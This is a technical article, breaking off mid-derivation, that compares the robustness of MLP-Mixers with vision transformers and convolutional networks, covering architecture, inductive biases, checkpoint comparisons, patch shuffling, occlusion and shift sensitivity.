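# Robustness, shift invariance and shape bias of MLP-Mixers compared with convolutional networks and vision transformers

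## How MLP-Mixers, vision transformers and convolutional networks process an image

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues introduced MLP-Mixer, a neural network architecture for classifying images, in *MLP-Mixer* (2021). Convolutional networks, the standard tool for computer vision since 2012, slide small filters over the image. Vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cut the image into square patches and pass information between them by self-attention, a mechanism that came from language models. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches, but it replaces self-attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and another matrix multiplication.

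The usual test for all three is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy means the percentage of validation photographs for which the network's top-ranked class is correct. Mixers do well on this test when they have enough training data. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained their largest Mixer on 300 million images and reached 87.94%, against 88.55% for the comparable vision transformer. Because the Mixer's design assumes very little about images, it is useful for finding out how much of a vision network's behaviour comes from its design and how much from its training data.

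### One picture through Mixer-B/16

Mixer-B/16 is the "base" size of the model with patches 16 pixels wide. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 non-overlapping patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix, shared by all patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, which also happens to have 768 entries.

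The picture is now a table **X** with 196 rows and 768 columns. A row describes one place in the picture. A column, or channel, records one feature at all 196 places. Twelve layers of identical shape then update the table, each in two steps:

$$\mathbf{U}_{*,i} = \mathbf{X}_{*,i} + \mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{X})_{*,i}\big), \quad i = 1,\dots,768$$

$$\mathbf{Y}_{j,*} = \mathbf{U}_{j,*} + \mathbf{W}_4\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{U})_{j,*}\big), \quad j = 1,\dots,196$$

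The top line is token mixing. It takes one column of the table (one feature at all 196 places), expands it to 384 hidden values with **W**₁, applies a smooth nonlinear function σ called GELU, and reduces it to 196 values with **W**₂. The same two matrices process all 768 columns. Only this step lets one part of the image affect another. The bottom line is channel mixing. It takes one row, expands its 768 values to 3,072, applies GELU and returns to 768, with the same matrices for all 196 rows. LayerNorm rescales the values to keep training stable, and each step adds its result to its input, so a layer only has to learn a correction.

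After the twelfth layer, the network averages the 196 rows into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce 1,000 class scores.

In each layer of Mixer-B/16, the two token-mixing matrices hold 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights, and the two channel-mixing matrices hold about 4.7 million. Only about 1.8 million of the model's 59 million weights, or about 3%, therefore combine information from different patches.

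**W**₁ has a separate column of weights for each of the 196 patch positions, so the network can distinguish the top left corner from the centre without added position information. However, the matrix fits only images with 196 patches. To use a trained Mixer on images of 448 by 448 pixels, which have four times as many patches, Tolstikhin and colleagues had to build a larger token-mixing MLP and fill it with copies of the old one.

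### Self-attention and convolution

ViT-B/16, the vision transformer of the same size, begins in the same way, with 196 patches and a shared linear embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then prepend one extra learned token, the class token, whose final state feeds the classifier, and add a learned position embedding to every token. With **z** for the table of 197 tokens, each of the twelve layers computes

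$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

The vision transformer's MLP is the same as the Mixer's channel-mixing step, with the same widths of 768 and 3,072, but the transformer mixes tokens with multi-head self-attention (MSA). Learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. For a given token, the network takes the product of its query with every token's key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The token's update is the average of all the values under these weights. In matrix form this is softmax(**QK**ᵀ/√d) **V**, where d is the length of a key. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these attention heads in parallel.

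A vision transformer computes its mixing weights separately for each image, from the content of the patches, whereas a Mixer learns weights that stay the same for every image. The effect of one patch on another in a Mixer still varies, because the GELU between **W**₁ and **W**₂ scales hidden values by an amount that depends on the image, but no step compares the contents of two patches. Reordering the tokens given to attention reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so a vision transformer needs position embeddings and a Mixer does not. Attention's computation grows with the square of the number of patches, while a Mixer's grows linearly. Attention's weight matrices also account for nearly all of the gap between ViT-B/16's 86 million weights and Mixer-B/16's 59 million.

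A convolutional network works on the pixel grid itself. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records the response at every position. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write out a tiny case, a 2 by 2 filter (call its entries p, q, r and s) on a picture of 2 by 3 pixels, as an ordinary matrix acting on the picture's six pixels in a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q & 0 & r & s & 0 \\ 0 & p & q & 0 & r & s \end{pmatrix}$$

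A general matrix of this shape has twelve free entries, while the convolution has four. The zeros make each output depend only on pixels close together (locality). The repeated entries apply the same filter across the image (weight sharing), so a filter that detects an edge on the left also detects it on the right. Each output of a later layer draws on a wider area of the image (its receptive field), so a deep network eventually combines distant regions, but only through many local steps. Most convolutional networks also reduce the resolution and add channels as they go deeper, whereas Mixers and plain vision transformers keep a table of one size throughout. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that most comparisons use, has about 25 million weights.

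### Inductive bias, equivariance and invariance

An inductive bias, or prior, is an assumption built into an architecture that favours some solutions before the network has seen any data. One is locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) defines as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. Another is weight sharing across positions, which leads to equivariance. A function f is equivariant to an operation T on images, such as a shift to the right, if f(Tx) = T f(x), so that the output moves as the input moves. It is invariant to T if f(Tx) = f(x), so that the output does not change.

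A convolution is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the border. Averaging its responses over all positions makes the result invariant to shifts, because an average does not depend on where the responses were. In a complete network, the steps that reduce resolution make this invariance inexact, but the architecture still favors it.

In a Mixer, the patch embedding and channel mixing are equivariant only to shifts by whole patches. Shifting the image by 16 pixels, the width of one patch, moves each token one place over, except at the borders, whereas shifting it by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Token mixing breaks even the equivariance to whole-patch shifts, because **W**₁ gives different positions different weights, and the final averaging cannot restore it. In a vision transformer, the position embeddings also break this equivariance. At the start of training they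 carry no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. A Mixer also has to learn this, in its token-mixing weights.

| | Plain MLP | Mixer | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality built in | none | within a patch | within a patch | in every layer |
| Weights shared across positions | none | patch embedding, channel mixing | patch embedding, MLP, attention matrices | all filters |
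| Weights that mix positions | learned, same for every image | learned, same for every image and every channel | computed from each image | learned small filters, same for every image |
| Layout of the picture | learned | learned in token mixing | learned in position embeddings | given |

The leftmost column matters because a Mixer differs from a plain MLP, although people often describe it as "just MLPs". A plain MLP takes the whole picture as one long list of numbers, and each hidden unit has a separate weight for every pixel. Reordering the pixels of every picture in the same way would not change what it can learn. A single layer of 768 such units on a 224-pixel picture needs about 116 million weights, twice as many as the whole of Mixer-B/16. Bachmann and colleagues trained plain MLPs on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their best result without additional data was 31.7%,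 after 5,000 passes through the training set with augmentation (random alteration of the training images). A small convolutional network, ResNet-18, reached 69.7% at the original resolution. Pre-training on a larger image set raised a deeper MLP to 43.3%, or 51.5% when they also used augmented copies of the test images. Mixer-B/16 reaches 76.44% when trained on ImageNet alone. Because the resolutions differ, these figures don't measure exactly how much patches and shared weights contribute, but the gap is too wide for resolution alone to explain.

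*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* treats patches as the locality prior that remains in a vision transformer. It removes this prior by giving the transformer every pixel as a separate token, with randomly initialised position embeddings. Patches are also the remaining locality prior in a Mixer.

Sharing the token-mixing MLP across channels is more unusual. Some convolutional networks also filter each channel separately, but they give every channel its own filter, whereas a Mixer uses one MLP for all 768 channels. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried giving each channel its own MLP, which multiplies the number of token-mixing weights by 768, and saw no noticeable improvement. They also point out that a Mixer is formally "a very special CNN", in which channel mixing is a convolution with a 1 by 1 filter and token mixing is a convolution whose filter covers the whole image and is shared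 by all channels. Typical convolutional networks, however, are not special cases of a Mixer.

A prior mainly reduces the amount of data a model needs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation fell a few percentage points short of ResNets of comparable size, and that the deficit disappeared with 14 to 300 million training images. Tolstikhin and colleagues ran a similar test on random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's private set of 300 million labelled images. On 3% of the images, every Mixer overfitted strongly (it fitted its training images but did poorly on new ones), and the ResNets overfitted less. As the subset grew, Mixer-L/16, the "large" size, kept improving while the ResNet levelled off. The same team found that shuffling the patches in the same way in every image did not reduce a Mixer's accuracy but considerably reduced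 a ResNet's, as expected from the table above.

Of the two patch-based designs, the Mixer seems to have the weaker prior. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained both on ImageNet with only basic preprocessing. Mixer-B/16 has fewer weights than ViT-B/16, yet it reached a lower training loss (0.45 against 0.65) and a much lower test accuracy (66.4% against 74.6%). They attribute this to the softmax, which constrains attention but has no counterpart in the token-mixing MLP. When they removed the softmax from ViT-B/16 to check, its training loss fell to 0.56 and its accuracy to 70.5%, about halfway to the Mixer's figures. This result supports their explanation, though it is only one ablation on one model.

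### Why released models are hard to compare

Training a large vision network is expensive, so most robustness studies download checkpoints, which are released sets of trained weights. Each checkpoint fixes the architecture, training data and training recipe together. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) used checkpoints and is one of the few studies to include Mixers. It compared the ten listed below, where ImageNet-1K is the ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-21K is a superset with 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

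| Checkpoint | Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 76.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 71.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 81.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 76.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 72.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K | 69.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 76.1 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | images with hashtags, then ImageNet-1K | 73.3 |
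| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | images with hashtags, then ImageNet-1K | 81.2 |

The SWSL ("semi-weakly supervised") models started from a set of roughly a billion social-media images. If the ViT-B/16 with 81.4% accuracy is more robust than Mixer-B/16, the cause could be attention, ten times as many training images, or higher overall accuracy. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

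Sources disagree about which data some Mixer weights were trained on. Google Research's *Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer Architectures* (2020), the official code repository, offers Mixer-B/16 and Mixer-L/16 in two versions each, one trained on ImageNet and one on ImageNet-21K. Many researchers load the weights from timm, a widely used library of image models, where the labels conflict. Wightman's *MLP-Mixer, ResMLP, and gMLP in PyTorch* (2021) tags the weights as pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but further down describes the same models as having "ImageNet-1k pretrained weights". Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* also lists ImageNet-21K. MMClassification, another model library, lists the Mixer weights it converted from timm as trained from scratch, with accuracies of 76.68% and 72.34%.

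Tolstikhin and colleagues report accuracies of 76.44% for Mixer-B/16 and 71.76% for Mixer-L/16 after training on ImageNet alone, and 80.64% and 82.89% after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. The larger model does worse with ImageNet alone because it overfits more, but better with the larger dataset. The Mixers that Benz and colleagues tested have almost exactly the ImageNet-only accuracies, so they were trained on 1.3 million images, not the 14 million that the timm tag implies.

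The recipe matters about as much as the data. For ImageNet alone Tolstikhin and colleagues trained for 300 passes with strong augmentation, including random distortions (RandAugment) and blends of pairs of images (mixup). Chen and colleagues replaced all this with basic cropping and got 66.4% from the same architecture. They then changed only the optimiser, to one called SAM, which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss:

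$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(w+\epsilon)$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, ε for a small change to them and ρ for the largest change allowed. Mixer-B/16 rose to 77.4%, ViT-B/16 from 74.6% to 79.9%, and ResNet-152, a convolutional network with about as many weights as the Mixer, from 78.5% to 79.3%. Models with weaker built-in priors gained more. Published accuracies for Mixer-B/16 are 66.4%, 76.4%, 77.4% and 80.6%, a wider spread than the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. A claim about "the robustness of Mixers" is therefore not very informative unless it names the checkpoint.

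Researchers have three ways of dealing with this, and none of them is sufficient.

A matched-accuracy comparison uses only models that score about the same on the ordinary test set. Among the checkpoints above, Mixer-B/16 (76.5%), ResNet-50 (76.1%) and ViT-B/16 (76.7%), all trained on ImageNet-1K, are a decent match. But models that match on one test set may not match on another. Benz and colleagues ran most of their attacks on a separate set of ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition. On those images, before any attack, ResNet-50 scores 93.0%, Mixer-B/16 86.2% and ViT-B/16 85.6%. They define attack success as the share of images that end up misclassified, so the rate for the Mixer starts about seven points higher than for ResNet-50.

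Models matched on size and accuracy can also differ in robustness because they were trained differently. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) did not test a Mixer, but it shows this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The two have similar numbers of weights (25 and 22 million) and similar accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under an attack that pastes patches of texture over up to a tenth of the picture, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the augmentations used for DeiT-S more than closed this 28-point gap, raising its accuracy under attack to 52.4% while its ordinary accuracy barely changed (76.7%).

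A shared training recipe removes that problem, but a recipe that suits one architecture can work badly for another. Bai and colleagues tried to train DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on adversarially perturbed images with the transformer's strong augmentation. DeiT-S trained well once they phased the augmentation in gradually, but ResNet-50 became unstable under it and collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. The convolutional recipe lowered DeiT-S's ordinary accuracy by 6.6 points. A shared recipe also doesn't keep accuracies level. Under Chen and colleagues' basic preprocessing, Mixer-B/16 trails ResNet-152 by 12 points, and adding SAM for both narrows the gap to 2, so the size of the architectural gap depends on the shared recipe.

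Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, made purely convolutional networks as robust as transformers, or more so, by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. A Mixer differs from a ResNet in most of these respects as well as in its token mixing, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of token mixing even if they were trained identically. Comparing a Mixer with a vision transformer comes closer to isolating it. The result can also depend on which model represents each architecture. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, note that earlier studies almost unanimously favoured transformers, but they found no clear winner when they used ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

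The remaining method is a regression on accuracy. Benz and colleagues observed that models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on corrupted images, so a higher score on corrupted images may only mean that a model is a better classifier overall. The regression fits a curve to many models that predicts performance on altered images from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance from that curve. This method uses all the models instead of the few that happen to match in accuracy. But the distance depends on each checkpoint's training data and recipe as well as its architecture, and on which models are included in the fit. Every ResNet that Chen and colleagues trained scores 76% or better, so a curve fitted to those ResNets would have to be extrapolated by almost ten points to reach a Mixer at 66.4%, and there is no particular reason to trust it that far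 out.

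## Shuffled and missing patches

Comparisons between checkpoints mix up the effects of architecture, data and training recipe, but some experiments compare a network with itself. One such experiment shuffles the patches of each image, in one of two ways that are easy to confuse. Researchers can shuffle every training image in the same way and train a new network on the result, which tests whether the architecture relies on built-in assumptions about image layout. Or they can train a network on ordinary images and shuffle only the test images, which tests whether what it learned depends on the layout. A Mixer's design guarantees that training on shuffled images does not lower its accuracy, but shuffling only the test images may.

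### Training on images shuffled in the same way

Suppose a picture has only four patches, numbered 1 (top left), 2 (top right), 3 (bottom left) and 4 (bottom right), and one channel records how blue each patch is. For a blue sky above a field, the column for this channel is (1, 1, 0, 0). If one hidden unit of the token-mixing MLP has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), its input is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, so the unit responds to pictures that are blue at the top and not at the bottom.

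If the patches of every picture are put in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the column becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the weights in their old order give 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The same weights in the new order, (−1, 1, −1, 1), give 0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 again.

This works for the whole network. Let **P** be the matrix that reorders the rows of the table **X**. Replace **W**₁ by **W**₁**P**ᵀ, which reorders its columns, and **W**₂ by **PW**₂, which reorders its rows. Since **P**ᵀ**P** is the identity, token mixing on the shuffled table gives

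$$\mathbf{P}\mathbf{X} + (\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_2)\,\sigma\big((\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{P}^{\top})\,\mathbf{P}\mathbf{X}\big) = \mathbf{P}\big(\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{X})\big)$$

which is the old output with its rows reordered. (The formula leaves out LayerNorm, which treats every row alike and so changes nothing here.) Channel mixing also treats every row alike and passes the new order on to the next layer, where the same replacement works again. The average at the end ignores order, so the class scores are identical.

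That shows only that a good solution exists for shuffled images, and training still has to find it. Every entry of **W**₁ starts as an independent draw from the same distribution, so **W**₁**P**ᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as **W**₁. If one training run starts from **W**₁ on ordinary images and another starts from **W**₁**P**ᵀ on shuffled ones, their gradients match entry by entry. Adam, the optimiser that Tolstikhin and colleagues used, adjusts each weight according to the history of its own gradient, so the runs still match after every step. This holds only if the shuffle comes after random cropping and flipping, because those operations need an intact picture.

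The same reasoning applies to pixels inside a patch. The embedding matrix has a separate set of weights for each of a patch's 768 numbers, so reordering those weights can undo a shuffle of the patch's pixels. The shuffle must be the same for every patch, because one matrix embeds all 196. A global shuffle fills each patch with 256 pixels from all over the image, in a different arrangement for each patch, so no single reordering of the weights can undo it.

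A ResNet has no position-specific weights to reorder, even when a shuffle moves only whole patches, because it applies the same small filters at every position. After a shuffle, the pixels on either side of a patch border come from unrelated parts of the picture, and the network has no weights that connect a patch directly to its old neighbours.

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 and ResNet50x1, a version of ResNet-50, on JFT-300M under three conditions: ordinary images, images with both the patches and the pixels within patches shuffled, and images with all pixels shuffled across the whole image. They measured linear five-shot accuracy by freezing each network and fitting a linear classifier to its outputs on five labelled images per ImageNet class. The Mixer's curves for ordinary and patch-shuffled images coincide, as the argument predicts, while the ResNet's accuracy fell significantly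 when patches were shuffled. Under the global shuffle, they report a drop of about 45% for the Mixer and about 75% for the ResNet.

These drops must be relative, although they aren't described that way in the text. A ResNet50x1 trained on JFT-300M reaches only 73.69% on ImageNet after full fine-tuning, and five-shot accuracy is normally lower, so it can't fall by 75 percentage points. The Mixer therefore kept a little more than half of its five-shot accuracy and the ResNet about a quarter.

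The Mixer's 45% loss roughly indicates how much it depends on the prior that its patches provide. A plain MLP has no such prior, so a global shuffle would not change its accuracy. Being unaffected by shuffling during training is therefore not a sign of a good architecture, since the plain MLP is by far the worst ImageNet classifier of these architectures.

The argument also applies to close relatives of the Mixer such as ResMLP, which the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) describes as a Mixer with one fully connected layer for token mixing instead of two. ResMLP has a separate weight for each pair of positions, and those weights can take any order too. Transformers can compensate for a shuffle by reordering their position embeddings. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet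 under six fixed patch orders, including row by row, column by column and a spiral. The order made almost no difference to its accuracy, which was about 37.5% every time, half of what a well-trained model of this size achieves. Order did affect three networks designed for long sequences. One of them, Transformer-XL, which processes a sequence in segments, gained 1.92 points with the column-by-column order and lost 6.43 with the spiral.

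A Mixer can also lose the guarantee if it includes a component that refers to the grid. *MixerFlow* (2023) uses Mixer layers in a normalising flow, a model that assigns probabilities to images. Its developers repeated the shuffle of patches and of pixels within patches, expecting no change, but found a slight one. They traced it to their "shift layer", which requires neighbouring patches to keep their original positions.

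### Shuffling only the test images

Tolstikhin and colleagues present their result under the heading of invariance to input permutations. The training procedure has this invariance, but the trained network does not, because its weights are fixed. In the four-patch example, a hidden unit with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) has an input of 2 for the ordinary picture and 0 for the shuffled one, and nothing in the network corrects for this.

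The equation above also implies that a trained Mixer gives a shuffled picture the same class scores it would give the original picture if the columns of **W**₁ and the rows of **W**₂ were shuffled in all twelve layers. Patch embedding and channel mixing, which hold about 97% of the weights, are unaffected, and each patch's own features still reach the final average through the skip connections. But the only weights that combine patches are now applied to the wrong patches. Someone who knew the shuffle could repair the network without retraining by reordering these weights to match, but this is impossible when every test picture gets a new random shuffle.

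Reordering a transformer's tokens only reorders attention's outputs, so a vision transformer without position embeddings gives exactly the same class scores for an image and for any shuffle of its patches. With position embeddings, shuffling pairs the patches with the wrong embeddings. The harm depends on how much the later layers rely on the embeddings, and training could in principle leave that reliance small. A Mixer has no separate position signal whose influence training could reduce, because the weights that mix the patches also encode position.

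In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut test images into grids, shuffled the pieces, and tested DeiT transformers and convolutional networks that had been trained on ordinary ImageNet images. The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy. A DeiT trained without position embeddings still classified ordinary images reasonably well and tolerated shuffling better than the standard version. Accuracy under shuffling peaked when the grid had as many cells as the transformer has patches, because shuffling then moves whole patches intact. Other grids can split patches or combine fragments of different ones. Naseer and colleagues concluded that position embeddings contribute little to a transformer's use of image structure.

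More recent measurements suggest that this conclusion goes too far. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four base-size transformers with learned position embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors into separate features, on the input to the third layer. About 20 of its 3,840 features encoded position, most of them covering a band of one or two rows or columns. When they permuted these features across patches without changing the image, ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points. Attention depends on which content is paired with which position, so this is close to shuffling the patches themselves, but not identical, because the autoencoder does not capture all of the position information. A loss of that size is consistent with Naseer and colleagues' observation that transformers withstand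 shuffling fairly well, but not with the view that position hardly matters to them.

Patch layout also affects which patches attend to each other. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) restricted attention in trained vision transformers to patches within a certain distance, without shuffling them. Accuracy declined gradually. Blocking the same number of patch pairs at random reduced accuracy much more, except in a large transformer trained on ImageNet-1K alone. This means that the other models had learned to rely on nearby patches. Blocking all attention between patches reduced accuracy only slightly in the last layers but greatly in the first ones.

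Many newer transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on a patch's row and column. These models resemble a Mixer in that position enters at every layer instead of once at the input. Mannes and colleagues switched the rotations off in only the first six of twelve layers. By the last layer, four such models had recovered 50% to 71% of their normal spatial structure, measured by how similar the internal vectors of nearby patches are. A Mixer could not recover from a shuffled picture in this way, because its later layers would also apply their weights to the wrong patches.

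Training can change tolerance to shuffling as much as architecture does. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet without the usual local textures, shuffling hurt them about as much as it hurt a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) reports that pasting patches from one training image into another made modern convolutional networks as tolerant of shuffled patches as vision transformers. Even with the architecture fixed, pre-training transformers with *CODI* (2026), a method that uses no labels, gave a small but consistent advantage under patch shuffling.

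There appears to be no published test of a Mixer, a ResMLP or a gMLP (another MLP-based design) on images shuffled only at test time. A Mixer should lose more accuracy than a vision transformer with position embeddings, because its patches interact only through weights tied to fixed positions, and shuffling changes the patches' positions. How much more is unclear, and the loss could be modest if a Mixer gets most of its accuracy from what it recognises in single patches.

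*Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) provides indirect evidence. It describes Mixers with fixed random permutations built into their mixing layers, which are present during training rather than introduced at test time. These permutations are also more disruptive than a reordering of patches. Small networks with them lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and replacing one of four blocks at a time showed that the loss came from the first block. The paper's explanation is that ordinary token-mixing weights can use the similarity between neighbouring patches, while randomly permuted ones cannot. Deeper networks lost less accuracy. Together with the attention experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, this suggests that the first few token-mixing layers would cause much of the damage from a test-time shuffle.

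### Missing patches

Under occlusion, where part of a picture is hidden, a transformer can leave out the hidden tokens, because the size of its weight matrices doesn't depend on the number of tokens and the softmax divides by a sum over only the tokens present. If a token gives four patches the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two patches are removed, the softmax gives the remaining two 0.57 and 0.43. These weights keep the same proportions and still sum to one. The remaining patches also keep their position embeddings, which encode their places in the picture.

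Training methods exploit this. The masked autoencoder runs its large encoder only on the visible patches, which saves computation (*Improving BERT with Hybrid Pooling Network and Drop Mask*, 2023). Removing tokens is also a cleaner way to hide an object than painting over it, since a black square adds something new to the picture. *SpurLens* (2025) removes tokens to hide objects from Qwen2-VL, a model that processes both images and text. Because Qwen2-VL merges its 14-pixel patches in groups of four, the method has to work in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and removes somewhat more than the object.

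A Mixer's token-mixing MLP takes exactly 196 numbers. In considering the design for text, *HyperMixer* (2022) describes the usual workaround of fixing a maximum length, padding shorter inputs to that length, and masking the padding. Deleting the columns of **W**₁ for the missing patches is equivalent to filling those places with zeros. Neither method rescales the remaining inputs. If a hidden unit adds up the same feature over four patches and two of them are missing, its input falls by about half, and the rest of the network receives a value that would normally represent a different input.

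Most occlusion tests blacken pixels instead of removing tokens, so they would run on a Mixer unchanged. In a test called PatchDrop, Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet validation picture into 196 patches, set the pixels of a random selection to zero and averaged the accuracy over five runs. With half of the patches black, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. The accuracy of the larger DeiT-B fell from 81.7% to 75.5% with half of the patches black and to 37% with 90% black. They also measured the correlation between each network's final features for a picture before and after occlusion, where 1 would mean that the missing patches made no difference.

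| Model | 25% of patches black | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

They attribute the transformers' tolerance to attention that adapts to each image. In maps averaged over the validation set, the early layers of DeiT-B attend to the whole image, and the later layers concentrate on the patches that are still visible. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, likewise found that attention helps a transformer ignore patches with natural corruptions. A Mixer cannot do this because its token-mixing weights are fixed, so a black patch gets the same weights as a dog's face would in the same position.

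Several checks support the result. Shifting the occlusion grid out of line with the transformers' own patches left the general pattern intact, although ViT-L's accuracy dropped noticeably. Blacking out individual pixels gave the same ranking with lower accuracies. The gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrowed considerably when the hidden pieces were very large, as in a 4 by 4 grid, probably because these can cover the whole object. Swin transformers, which average their tokens at the end instead of using a class token, were also more robust than ResNet-50. Mixers average their tokens too, so this step alone should not make them fragile.

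In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224-pixel image. DeiT-S scored between 62.6% and 63.1% in all four corners, while ResNet-50 scored about 5%. The corners are exactly six patches apart, so the picture's patch vectors are the same in every corner and only their positions change. A Mixer would apply different token-mixing weights to the picture in each corner.

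But ResNet-50 does not represent all networks with fixed mixing weights well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) includes ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, in a similar patch-dropping test. Accuracies there start near 97%, so they are not comparable with Naseer and colleagues' figures. Over five steps of increasing occlusion, ResNet-50 fell from 96.7% to 6.7%, ConvNeXt-B from 97.8% to 93.0% and ViT-B from 97.5% to 92.8%. ConvNeXt's filters, like ResNet-50's, do not adapt to the image. Attention is therefore not necessary for withstanding missing patches, and we cannot predict how a Mixer would perform just from its lack of attention. Model size also matters, since the smallest ConvNeXt ended at 81.4% and the smallest ViT at 80.1%.

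Part of the difference comes from training. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) tested ViT-S and ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Pre-training on partly hidden images made both significantly more robust to occlusion, as did augmentations that replace part of a picture, such as random erasing (with noise) and CutMix (with a piece of another picture). The DeiT recipe includes both augmentations, so a DeiT has already been trained on partly replaced images before an occlusion test, while a conventionally trained ResNet-50 has not.

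No occlusion measurements seem to exist for a Mixer, ResMLP or gMLP either. A Mixer's fixed weights and fixed input length both suggest that it would lose more accuracy than a vision transformer, but the ConvNeXt figures are a reason not to expect a collapse like ResNet-50's. PatchDrop would be easy to run on a Mixer, since it needs only a released checkpoint and the validation images, but the result would be harder to interpret. Tolstikhin and colleagues list RandAugment and mixup as their ImageNet augmentations, but not random erasing or CutMix, so if a Mixer did worse than DeiT, the training recipe might be the cause. A fair test would train both models with the same patch-removing augmentations and compare them at similar accuracy on intact images.

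## Why a one-pixel shift can change the output

A small camera movement can shift the whole image by a pixel or more. People don't notice the difference, but it can change a network's output. A Mixer is sensitive to shifts by whole patches because its token-mixing weights depend on position, and to smaller shifts because its patch grid is fixed.

### Whole patches and single pixels

Take a picture that consists of one row of three patches, with the values x₁, x₂ and x₃ for one feature, and a single token-mixing matrix, as in ResMLP. Shift the picture one patch to the right and let the patch that falls off the edge come back on the left, so that the values become x₃, x₁, x₂. The three outputs move one place as well, whatever the picture contains, only if the matrix has the form

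$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \\ c & a & b \\ b & c & a \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of a circulant weight matrix repeats the row above it, moved one place to the right, so the weight between two patches depends only on their relative position. For 196 patches, the matrix has 196 free weights, while an ordinary one has 196² = 38,416.

A Mixer has two matrices with a GELU between them, which loosens the condition slightly. Let **S** be the matrix that shifts the tokens by one place. Token mixing respects the shift if some reordering **Q** of the 384 hidden units satisfies

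$$\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{W}_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{W}_2$$

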